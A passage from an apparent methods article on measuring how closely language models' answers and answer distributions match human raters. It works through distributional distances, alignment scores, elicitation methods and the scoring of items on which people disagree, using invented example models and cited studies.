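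With more than two labels, the equivalent is one success rate per label, or a separate kappa for each label, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends. Balanced accuracy gives every label equal weight, so a few noisy items with a very rare label can shift the overall score, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge.

The best single summary depends on the purpose. For choosing a judge to compare models, balanced accuracy or J is a good default, with phi as a check when each model supplies only a few hundred replies. If people will act on individual flags, the share of flags that are correct at the prevalence they will face is more useful than any agreement statistic. Kappa or alpha is suitable for assessing whether a model could replace a human rater, as long as the items are a random sample and the study reports the same statistic between people on those items.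 Studies should always report the prevalence alongside the chosen statistic, because a kappa of 0.43 could come from a judge that is right 90% of the time when 5% of items are harmful, or about 70% of the time when half are.

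## Comparing the model's answer distribution with people's

Accuracy, kappa and Cramér's V compare individual labels, whereas a distributional distance compares the share of people who give each answer with the share of the time the model gives it. The simplest such distance, *total variation*, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If 60% of people call an act wrong and a model does so 90% of the time, the shares differ by 0.3 for "wrong" and 0.3 for "not wrong", so total variation is 0.3. It ranges from 0 when the shares are identical to 1 when the model never gives an answer that people give. A low value means that the model closely reproduces human disagreement, which may or may not be desirable.

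People's shares come from counting their answers. A model's shares depend on how researchers ask for them.

### Three ways to get a model's distribution

Language models write text in small units called tokens and assign a probability to every possible next token. If a question's options are lettered A to D, a researcher can read the probabilities of all four letters from a single query. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this for nine models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They kept only the probabilities of the option letters, except "refused", and rescaled them to add up to 1. They compared refusal rates separately. This is necessary because a model that refuses 95% of the time could still match people perfectly on the remaining 5%.

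Skipping the rescaling causes a different error. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) gave a small Llama model questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, and calculated the model's probability for each answer people had given. These probabilities summed to almost 0, so the gaps between them and people's shares summed to about 1. Total variation is half that sum, so it was about 0.5, although a model that gives none of the human answers should score 1. When Jo instead generated 100 answers per question, grouped similar ones and rescaled their probabilities, the model scored 1 on about 30% of the questions.

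Some providers reveal the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses the top five. If the probabilities of the valid answers among them add up to less than 0.90, it excludes that case from any analysis that needs the full distribution. Numbers also need care because some models write 23 as "2" followed by "3", so the probability of the token "2" covers both the answer 2 and every answer in the twenties.

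*Repeated sampling* avoids these problems. Researchers ask the same question many times with the temperature above zero and count the answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked each of 193 survey questions 500 times. Small samples give noisier estimates. If a model's true split is 60 to 40, an estimate from ten answers will be off by 12 points on average, and one from 500 answers by about 2. Researchers can also ask for a string of answers in one reply, such as 30 letters in a row, which costs less.

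The third method is to ask the model to give a percentage for each option. This works with any model, including those whose providers don't reveal probabilities, and needs only one reply per question. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares this method with a prompt that asks for a single answer.

### Why the methods disagree

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the methods on questions about politics, world affairs and books. The prompts told each model which group of people to imitate. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with a guess that gives every answer equal probability.

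| Source of the distribution | Mean total variation from people |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.550 |
| Token probabilities after adjusting the temperature | 0.273 |
| 30 answers in one reply | 0.278 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| Equal share for every option | 0.363 |

GPT-4 did much worse than an even guess when measured by its token probabilities, but much better when measured by the percentages it stated. The 30-answer method is at a disadvantage because even 30 answers drawn from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

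The main cause is that token probabilities concentrate on one or two options. Meister and colleagues showed this with a biased coin. Their prompt gave the chance of heads and asked the model to simulate a flip, but the probability the model assigned to the heads token was often far from that chance. The model came much closer when it stated percentages or wrote out a sequence of flips.

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities and removes part of the error. In Jo's tests on opinion questions, using one temperature for all questions cut the mean distance between the model's answers and people's from 0.22 to 0.17. But changing the temperature can't change which option is most likely. Choosing the best temperature also requires human answers, so the adjusted figures are for a model that researchers have partly fitted to people.

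Sampled answers can be just as concentrated. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked a Llama model 300 times to choose a destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. At a low temperature, it chose Chicago O'Hare every time. At a temperature of 1, it chose O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago's other airport, Midway, the rest of the time. When asked for percentages instead, it spread them over about 35 airports.

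A model's stated percentages and its token probabilities can even differ on which answer is most popular. In *Speak vs. Know*, three models predicted how people in various countries answer the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. Neither method was clearly better at identifying people's most popular answer, but the stated percentages matched people's answers better overall because they were more spread out.

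The right method depends on what the study claims. Stated percentages measure what a model can report about a group's opinions, so they suit a study that uses the model to forecast a survey. A study of the model's own values needs sampling, which shows how the model's answers are distributed when people use it. Token probabilities are a quicker but unreliable way to estimate this distribution. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that the most likely first token often differs from the answer a model goes on to write.

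*Speak vs. Know* proposes a weighted average of the distribution a model reports for people and the model's own token probabilities. Across six models, averaging raised the share of questions on which the top answer matched that of the token probabilities from 71.6% to 95.6%, while the mean total variation distance from people's answers rose only from 0.288 to 0.338. The average may simulate a respondent better, but it measures neither what the model reports about people nor how the model answers.

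Prompting the model to reason before answering can also change how well its answers match people's. Libovický found that sampled answers from a Mistral model moved much closer to Americans' answers when the model reasoned first. *Beyond Averages* (2026) recommends asking for direct answers in studies of how much people vary, because these kept more of the variation in people's answers. Neither style is a safe default, so a study should test both.

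Averaging several sets of stated percentages improves the match more dependably. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) had a model predict how annotators would divide over sarcasm, irony and other judgments. Averaging its predictions reduced the distance from people on all four data sets, by 8% to 9%. Some gain is almost automatic, because the averaged prediction can't be further from people than the individual predictions are on average, and it is closer whenever their errors partly cancel. Researchers who average ten replies should therefore not compare their score with one based on a single reply.

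### Two models that fail in different ways

Models A to D gave one label per scenario. Models E and F answered each of the same 100 scenarios many times. E always gave the human majority label. F reproduced the human split exactly on the 30 contested scenarios, but on the 70 unanimous ones it gave the human answer only 90% of the time.

E's total variation distance from people is 0.4 on each contested scenario, because it never gives the answer that four in ten of them chose. Its mean distance over all 100 scenarios is 30 × 0.4 ÷ 100 = 0.12. F's distance is 0.1 on each unanimous scenario, so its mean is 70 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.07. F is therefore closer to people on this measure. However, if each model answered only once per scenario, E's accuracy would be 1.00 and F's would average 0.81.

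Total variation weights every percentage point of difference equally, so F's occasional approval of an act that all ten people condemn counts the same as any other ten-point gap.

*Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* compares shares by their ratio. With p for people's share of an option and q for the model's share,

KL from human to model = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

The sum runs over the options, and any option with p = 0 adds nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL from model to human swaps p and q. The two directions usually give different values, so KL is not a true distance, and neither direction has an upper limit.

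*Jensen-Shannon divergence* removes both problems. It averages the two distributions into a midpoint m, then takes the mean of KL from p to m and KL from q to m. The result is the same in either direction, and it is always finite because m includes every option that people or the model used. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit and the maximum is 1. On a contested scenario, E's shares are 1 and 0 and people's are 0.6 and 0.4, so the midpoint is 0.8 and 0.2. The two KL values are 0.322 and 0.151 bits, so the divergence is their mean, 0.236 bits.

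Many studies report the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, called the *Jensen-Shannon distance*. Taking the square root makes it a true distance in the mathematical sense, but it can change which model ranks closer when the values for each question are averaged.

| Measure, averaged over 100 scenarios | E | F | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.12 | 0.07 | F |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.071 | 0.036 | F |
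| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.146 | 0.159 | E |
| KL from human to model (nats) | infinite | 0.074 | F |
| KL from model to human (nats) | 0.153 | infinite | E |

Taking the square root enlarges small divergences by a larger factor than large ones. F's divergence on a unanimous scenario is 0.052, and its square root is 0.228, more than four times as large. E's divergence on a contested scenario roughly doubles, from 0.236 to 0.486. F has many small errors and E has fewer large ones, so taking the square root of each scenario's divergence before averaging favours E.

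Jensen-Shannon figures are also easy to misread because the unit varies. In their airport study, Huang and colleagues use nats in some tables, bits in another and the square root in others, and they warn readers not to compare them directly. The gap between the sampled and stated distributions was 0.64 bits at the low temperature, which equals 0.44 nats. The square root of the divergence is 0.80 if it is measured in bits, or 0.67 if it is measured in nats.

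### The direction of KL, and smoothing

Whether E or F is closer to people depends only on the direction of the KL divergence. KL from human to model divides by the model's share of each answer. It is infinite for E because E never gives the minority answer that 40% of people gave, which makes the divisor zero. KL from model to human divides by people's share, so it is infinite for F, which sometimes gives an answer that none of the ten people gave.

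KL divergence from human to model mainly penalises the model for leaving out opinions that people hold, while KL divergence from model to human mainly penalises it for giving answers that nobody gives. Both can be reasonable aims, but readers can't tell which one was tested if a report specifies only "KL divergence". Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, warn that reversing the order could change a study's conclusion about whether a model represents people.

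Infinite values also arise by chance when samples are small. An option that 2% of people would choose may get no votes from ten people, and one that a model gives 2% of the time may not appear in 20 samples. The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which adds a small constant to every share and rescales the shares to sum to 1. The size of the constant affects the result. The table below applies smoothing to the distribution in the formula's denominator.

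| Constant | Human to model: E | Human to model: F | Model to human: E | Model to human: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.628 | 0.074 | 0.154 | 0.257 |
| 0.01 | 0.362 | 0.080 | 0.161 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.128 | 0.223 | 0.001 |

Measured from model to human, E is closer with a constant of 0.001 and F is closer with 0.01. Measured from human to model, F remains closer, but E's value falls by almost three quarters between the top row and the bottom one. E's value would grow without limit as the constant approached zero, so the tiny number a program adds to avoid an error message can determine most of the score.

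With ten people, a constant of 0.1 is equivalent to adding one imaginary vote for each label, which is a common choice even though 0.1 may look extreme. It changes a unanimous vote from 10–0 to 11–1, which lowers the human answer's share from 100% to 92%. F gives the human answer 90% of the time on those scenarios, which is so close to 92% that its errors almost disappear from the comparison.

A study that needs KL divergence should fix the direction and the smoothing constant in advance and report both. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence don't need smoothing, which is a good reason to prefer them for small panels.

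### Ordered answers

Total variation, KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence all ignore the order of the options. Shuffling the labels "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" in the same way for people and the model would leave all three unchanged. *Wasserstein distance* takes order into account. It is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, measured as the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. On a scale with equal steps, it equals the sum of the absolute gaps between the two distributions' running totals, counted from the bottom of the scale.

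Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the successive options on a four-point scale, and a model chooses each option 25% of the time. People's running totals after the first three options are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, and the model's are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The gaps of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15 add up to a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 steps.

With only two options, every move is one step, so Wasserstein distance equals total variation. E's 0.12 and F's 0.07 therefore hold for both.

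Wasserstein distance treats all steps on the answer scale as equally large. Moving from "agree" to "neutral" counts the same as moving from "agree" to "strongly agree", though many people would regard the first as a bigger change. It can also miss the shape of opinion. If half of people choose 1 and half choose 5, a model that always answers 3 and one that always answers 1 are both two steps away on average.

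Comparing averages would be even worse. In *Beyond Averages*, models approximated people's average responses well but did worse than a simple baseline at matching whole distributions. Libovický calculated both the squared difference between averages and the KL divergence across models, languages and countries. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.465, so the choice between them can easily change which setup looks best.

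### The alignment score of Santurkar and colleagues

Santurkar and colleagues converted Wasserstein distance into an alignment score, which later studies of survey answers have widely adopted:

score = 1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance on one question and N is the number of options, so N − 1 is the largest possible distance. Averaging over questions gives a figure between 0 and 1.

The scale makes weak models look good. The table applies it to the question on which people's shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

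| Model's answers | W | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same shares as people | 0 | 1.00 |
| Each option equally often | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Always the second option | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always the first option, people's favourite | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| People's shares in reverse (10%, 20%, 30%, 40%) | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always the last option | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A model that chooses at random scores 0.83. A model whose answer distribution is the reverse of the public's scores 0.67, and the lowest possible score here is 0.33. A score of zero is possible only when everyone chooses one end of the scale and the model always chooses the other.

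This may explain an odd result from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models and found that OpenAI's ada, one of the smallest, was closest to all five political groups, from very conservative to very liberal. It scored between 0.79 and 0.82, while the far more capable text-davinci-003 scored between 0.66 and 0.72. A weak model that barely distinguishes between the options would produce this pattern, because its flat distribution is never very far from anyone's. The answers from text-davinci-003 were highly concentrated. For example, they showed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden.

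Flat human opinion has a similar effect. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models with 66 countries and regions and found that DeepSeek-R1 was surprisingly close to Mongolia. They suggested that the model might have picked up Mongolian attitudes indirectly, through regional media. *Speak vs. Know*, by the same researchers, found that Mongolia was also the second closest of the 66 to OLMo, a model whose training data contained almost no Mongolian text. It gives a simpler explanation, which is that Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, and so are the percentages that models state.

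Differences between scores are also smaller than they look, because so much of the scale goes unused. Liu and colleagues' scores for DeepSeek-R1 range from 0.79 for Egypt to 0.90 for the United States, a spread of only about 0.11. GPT-5 had the highest average of the models they tested, at 0.86, but that figure can't be interpreted without knowing what guessing evenly across the answer options would score on the same questions.

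One solution is to measure improvement over the even guess, in the same way that kappa measures improvement over chance:

improvement = 1 − (model's mean distance ÷ even guess's mean distance)

For Meister and colleagues' GPT-4 results, this gives 0.37 for stated percentages, 0.23 for the 30-answer method and −0.52 for token probabilities. In the four-option example, the random model's score drops from 0.83 to 0. The ratio becomes unstable when people are split almost evenly, because the even guess is then already very close to their answer distribution. For a country like Mongolia, reporting the two distances side by side is better.

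### One distance per question, then the average

Researchers have to calculate the distance for each question and then average the distances, because pooling all the answers first can make a useless model look perfect. In the invented data, the ten people label scenarios "wrong" 24% of the time overall. A model that ignores the text and labels each scenario "wrong" at random 24% of the time would have the same pooled shares as the people.

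| Model | Distance between pooled answers | Mean distance per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 24% "wrong" | 0 | 0.29 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Pooling reverses the ranking of the three models. The random model uses "wrong" too rarely on the ten scenarios that everyone condemns and too often on the 60 that everyone accepts, and these errors cancel out when pooled. The pooled distance can never be larger than the mean distance per scenario, so pooling can only make a model look closer to people. It is still useful for checking whether a model is stricter than people overall, as comparing the marginals is in a two-by-two table.

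Meister and colleagues, Santurkar and colleagues, and Williams and colleagues all average over questions, which leaves out how answers to different questions are correlated. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of making a model imitate a social group. Fine-tuning brought the answers to individual questions closer to people's, but prompting with a persona reproduced the correlations between questions slightly better.

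### Which distances current studies choose

Most recent studies choose Wasserstein distance for ordered options. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) prefers it to KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence because it penalises near misses less than distant ones.

Researchers agree less on which measure to use for unordered options. Elle uses Jensen-Shannon distance, and so does *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), because it is symmetric and bounded. Williams and colleagues use total variation, and Ruiz and colleagues use the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation. Total variation is easy to combine with Wasserstein distance, since the two are equal if every move between options counts as one step. A study with both ordered and unordered questions can therefore average them on one scale, after dividing each Wasserstein distance by N − 1. Total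 variation also avoids the square root that put E ahead of F.

Deciding which options have an order takes judgment. *Reading Between the Tokens* treats education as unordered, although levels of schooling have an obvious order. Santurkar and colleagues treated all their survey questions as ordered, but according to *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, only about 40% of them have clearly ordered options. One question without a clear order asks whether men or women in high office are more honest, with "no difference" as the third option. Listing that option last puts "men" and "women" one step apart, but listing it in the middle would put them two steps apart. Santurkar and colleagues handled some of these cases by giving a final "neither" or "about the same" the average position of the other options.

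The answer-format study combines Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distance with equal weight, in a measure meant for questions that fall between the two types. For free-text answers, though, the Jensen-Shannon part made up about two thirds of the total because its values were larger.

The same study found that the format can reverse the ranking of models. Mistral 7B was closest to people when it chose an option or answered freely, and furthest from them when it rated its agreement with each option separately. Gemma 12B showed the opposite pattern. The researchers turned the ratings into shares by averaging them for each option and rescaling the averages to add up to 1, which tends to produce flat distributions. For example, four options with average ratings of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 get shares of 37.5%, 25%, 25% and 12.5%, even if the model would always choose the first. The researchers therefore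 attribute part of the apparent improvement to the method.

A similar problem arises in Elle's work on reward models, which score replies during the training of other models. A reward model gives each option a score instead of choosing one, and Elle converts the scores into shares with an exponential formula called softmax. Scores of 1 and 0 become shares of 73% and 27%, while scores of 3 and 0 become 95% and 5%, although the preferred option is the same. Alignment with all respondents in one data set ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models, and some of that range may come from how widely each model spaces its scores. Elle puts more weight on which social groups each model is closest to, and this was fairly consistent across models.

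Reporting several distances helps only if they are calculated on the same questions. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models' token probabilities with public opinion in Asia, particularly on religion. Its main measures were Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance, which is based on the square roots of the shares, and it used the alignment score as a supporting measure. For a small Llama model in Taiwan, one table gives an alignment score of 0.95 next to a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.88.

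A score of 0.95 and a divergence of 0.88 can't come from the same ordinary survey questions. Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits is never larger than total variation, which is never larger than Wasserstein distance in steps. With four options, a score of 0.95 means a Wasserstein distance of 0.15 steps, so the divergence could be at most 0.15. A divergence of 0.88 with the same score would require questions with about 19 options. The surrounding text suggests that the score comes from the non-religious questions and the divergence from the religious ones. A reader who took 0.95 as a summary of the whole row would conclude that the model was close to Taiwanese opinion on religion, but the divergence shows it was very far away.

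## Handling items on which people disagree

A distributional distance rewards a model for matching human disagreement, but some disagreement isn't worth matching. A 6-to-4 vote can come from careless raters, an unclear question or a real difference of values, and the item should be scored differently in each case.

### Where disagreement comes from

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes several sources of trouble in human labels. *Error* means a rater didn't follow the instructions. *Ambiguity* means the instructions don't contain enough information to determine the label. *Subjectivity* means the label depends on the rater's values, feelings or beliefs.

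When raters disagree only because some made mistakes, the item still has a right answer. Researchers should retrain or replace careless raters, collect more labels and score the model against the majority. A distributional distance would be a bad choice here because, if everyone thinks an act is wrong but raters press the wrong key one time in ten, it favours a model that also errs one time in ten over a model that never does.

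An ambiguous item needs rewriting. If that isn't possible, adding raters won't help, because the item has no single right label. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends giving such items a set of labels or an explicit "ambiguous" label, and reporting how often a system abstains on them. The same approach could apply to moral scenarios that leave out a crucial fact.

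When people's values differ, every label accurately records someone's view. Researchers should then score the model against each rater or compare the distribution of its answers with that of the raters' answers, and report whose views they collected.

Going back to the raters can show why they disagreed, which the vote count doesn't reveal. When people label an item again, careless errors tend not to recur, but differences of value usually do. Researchers can also show raters each other's labels, as in *ToxiREX* (2026), a data set of toxic comments. Its raters first gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked answers that were equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement came from different readings of the comment.

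Asking raters how sure they are is less useful, because people on both sides of a close vote can be fairly certain. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked five people to label whether one statement follows from another in each item and to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.4 on unanimous items and still 4.7 on items that split 3 to 2.

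### The four models, divided by consensus

Scoring the unanimous and contested scenarios separately gives a different picture from overall accuracy.

| Model | Matches, unanimous (of 70) | Matches, contested (of 30) | Overall accuracy | Kappa, unanimous | Kappa, contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 14 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 66 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0 |
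| D | 0 | 6 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −0.50 |

C has six more matches than A on the unanimous scenarios and ten fewer on the contested ones. A is ahead in the overall figures, which don't show that C does better on the unanimous scenarios.

A's lead on the contested scenarios doesn't measure its judgment. A never uses the label "wrong", so it matches the majority on the 20 of 30 scenarios where the majority label is "not wrong". C labels all 30 "wrong", and B labels 60% of them "wrong" whichever way the vote went. All three models have a kappa of 0, which means they match the majority side of a close vote no better than chance. C's lead on the unanimous scenarios, by contrast, comes from correctly identifying ten acts that everyone condemns.

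### Five ways to score contested items

*Dropping these items* leaves only the unanimous scenarios, where the order is B, C, A. This is reasonable for testing whether a model knows settled norms, but it leaves out the questions on which people most need advice.

*Keeping the majority label* treats a 6 to 4 vote the same as a 10 to 0 vote. It suits a system that must make one decision per item and follow the majority.

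*Weighting by consensus* makes close votes count for less, but the ranking of A and C depends on the weight. Suppose a unanimous scenario counts as 1. C leads A by six matches on the unanimous scenarios and trails by ten on the contested ones, so the two tie if a contested scenario counts as 0.6, the majority's share of the vote. A smaller weight puts C ahead. The margin of the vote, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, is one natural choice and gives weighted accuracies of 0.84 for A, 0.96 for B and 0.89 for C.

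*Scoring against each rater* produces the same ranking as weighting by the margin when there are two labels. If p is the majority's share, the majority label matches a randomly chosen person with probability p, and the other label with probability 1 − p. Giving the majority label therefore raises the probability of a match by 2p − 1, which is the margin. The margin is 0.2 for a contested scenario, so A's ten extra matches with the majority amount to only two extra matches with individuals on average.

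*Comparing distributions* adds nothing to scoring against each rater if the model gives one label per item. Total variation is then 1 minus the share of people who chose that label, so both methods rank models the same way. They can rank models differently when a model answers each item repeatedly. Model E always gives the majority label and matches a random person 88% of the time. Model F reproduces the 6 to 4 splits but errs one time in ten on unanimous scenarios, and it matches a random person 79% of the time. F still does better on total variation. Scoring against individuals takes dissenters into account, but it doesn't reward a model for giving their labels.

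A cruder option is to make "ambiguous" a third label. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) gave this label to dilemmas in which 40% to 60% of people's answers favoured breaking a moral rule, and sorted models' repeated answers in the same way. For the best-matching model from each of six providers, agreement with people ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. The study used only 20 dilemmas, so each one moves the score by 0.05. On the invented data, this method would give E 0.70 and F 1.00, because F's errors on unanimous scenarios are too rare to change its label for any of them.

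### *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* provides the most direct evidence on contested moral questions. It uses 1,618 real dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 per dilemma. The dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral terms, partly because models tended to favour the narrator. They kept only the 7.2% of retellings that GPT-4o-mini never identified as coming from the forum, to reduce the chance that models had memorised the replies.

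Ten models judged each dilemma "acceptable" or "unacceptable" as many times as people had. The measure is the absolute difference between the shares of human and model answers that were "acceptable". With two labels, this is the total variation distance. The researchers also tested a "council" that drew its answers from several models.

| Source of answers | Mean difference, temperature 0 | Mean difference, temperature 1 |
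|---|---|---|
| Council of models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Three OpenAI models | 0.29 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Three Claude models | 0.34 to 0.41 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DBRX models | 0.34 to 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.34 |

Models came close to people when at least 90% of human verdicts agreed. The difference grew as consensus fell, reaching about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the council near an even split. Even there, models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable" according to the preprint of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. It is unclear whether this makes models more lenient than people, because 63% of human verdicts favoured the narrator according to the preprint, but 63% went against the narrator according to the published version.

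Part of the growing difference comes from the measure itself. The study has about 324 dilemmas in each of five consensus bands. At the midpoint of each band, two trivial strategies would score as follows.

| Share of people on the larger side | Always give the majority answer | Answer half and half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
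| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rise shows that models commit to one side far more than people collectively do. It isn't evidence that they understand contested dilemmas less well, because a model that always gave the majority's view would also do worse as consensus fell. On average, tossing a coin for every verdict would do about as well as the OpenAI models and better than the other seven.

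The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values in their explanations, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. The researchers used this finding to steer the models, sampling sets of values in proportion to how often people mentioned them on each topic and telling the model to judge by those values. The mean difference fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.24 to 0.11 on 300 new dilemmas.

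In the most divided band, the reported gap between the model's share and the human share fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The 0.05 is surprisingly low, because even a model whose odds exactly matched the human share would miss it by about 0.07 on average, through chance, if it answered 32 times. The overall improvement is more believable.

All ten models are now several generations old. People who comment on one English-language forum are not a representative sample of the public, and they can read earlier replies before they post, so their verdicts may agree more than independent ones would.

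### How contested items flatter a judge

Contested items can also make an LLM judge look as reliable as people. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a data set in which five people had decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the human majority label with the most common of 20 answers from Claude 3 Sonnet.

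| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha, model and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Unanimous | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five people agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to agree with people slightly more than they agree with each other. This apparent advantage comes entirely from the items on which people disagreed. On the unanimous items, the model clearly agrees with people less than they agree with each other.

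The grouping largely determines the values in the human column. Alpha must be 1 when all five people agree, and a 3 to 2 vote allows only four matches among the ten pairs of raters. The most informative result is that the model gave a different label on 11% of the items that all five people labelled alike, though a sixth person would also have differed on some of those items. These errors are worth reading first, especially in safety work, because disagreement among the five people can't explain them.

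If two people disagree on a yes-or-no item, a third label chosen at random must match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues use a simulation to illustrate that the more such items a data set contains, the better a random labeller compares with people. They therefore recommend reporting agreement separately for items with high and low consensus.

They also propose a distance for studies with too few raters to estimate a distribution for each item. It groups items by their majority label, pools the answers in each group, and averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence between people and the model across groups. Pooling within groups can still hide errors on individual items, just as pooling all the answers does. In the invented data, on the scenarios that most people label "wrong", 80% of people's votes are for "wrong", and B labels exactly 80% of those scenarios "wrong". The distance for that group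 is 0, and it would still be 0 if all ten people had labeled the other four scenarios "wrong".

### Matching labels and matching uncertainty

A model can give the right label without recognising which items divide people. *Entropy* measures how divided the answers to one item are:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of answers on each option. An item with unanimous answers has an entropy of 0 bits, a 6 to 4 split has 0.97, and an even split between two labels has 1. *Entropy correlation* is the correlation, across items, between the entropy of people's answers and the entropy of the model's answers. It is high when the model's answers vary most on the items that divide people most.

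F has an entropy of 0.47 bits on every unanimous scenario and 0.97 on every contested one, so its entropy correlation is 1. E never varies its answers, so its correlation is undefined. Entropy does not depend on which label gets which share of the answers, so a model that reversed all of F's splits would also score 1. Entropy correlation therefore needs to be reported with accuracy or a distance measure.

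Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, measured entropy correlation on 2,000 Reddit comments that people had sorted into 28 emotions. They asked four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to label each comment 40 times. The correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a much smaller model that other researchers had trained on the same collection.

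The models' labels followed people's fairly well for gratitude and love, which usually come with telltale words, and poorly for approval and realisation, which depend more on context. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' labels and people's rose as people disagreed more, but it was between 0.31 and 0.56 bits even on comments where all the raters agreed, compared with 0.10 for the small trained model. Failing to reproduce people's uncertainty therefore explains only part of the models' error.

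Three to five people labelled each comment, which is very few for estimating entropy. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured the problem using sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. Entropies calculated from three of the labels correlated at only 0.44 with those calculated from all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten labels and 0.85 with 20. If emotion labels behave similarly, even a perfect model could not have scored much above the 0.47 that the small trained model achieved.

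In the main experiment, Kohli trained a small language model on the human answer distributions and varied the number of raters used to produce them. The table shows the improvement over training on majority labels for each number of raters, as a percentage of the improvement with all the raters. The safety data are chatbot conversations that at least 58 people rated safe or unsafe.

| Raters per item | Sentence pairs: KL divergence | Sentence pairs: entropy correlation | Safety data: KL divergence | Safety data: entropy correlation |
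|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |

KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few raters can estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the smaller shares, which take more raters to estimate well. These percentages describe training, so they don't show how many raters an evaluation needs, but the same reasoning applies.

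Grouping scenarios by consensus among only three raters puts many contested ones in the wrong group. Suppose 60% of a population thinks an act is wrong. Three people chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time, which would put the scenario in the unanimous group. Their majority label will be the population's minority view 35% of the time. With ten people, the chance of a unanimous vote is less than 1%.

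### Should a model reproduce disagreement?

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) give the standard definition of a *distributionally pluralistic* model, which is one that gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. They argue that training on average preferences treats human variation as noise, and that AI systems should reflect the diversity of human values because that diversity is itself desirable.

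The argument is strongest for widely used models. If millions of people ask a model about a question that divides the public 60 to 40, and it always gives the majority view, they all get the same advice despite the close split. Over time the minority view could fade from public discussion without anyone having refuted it, and no developer has an obvious right to settle such questions for everyone.

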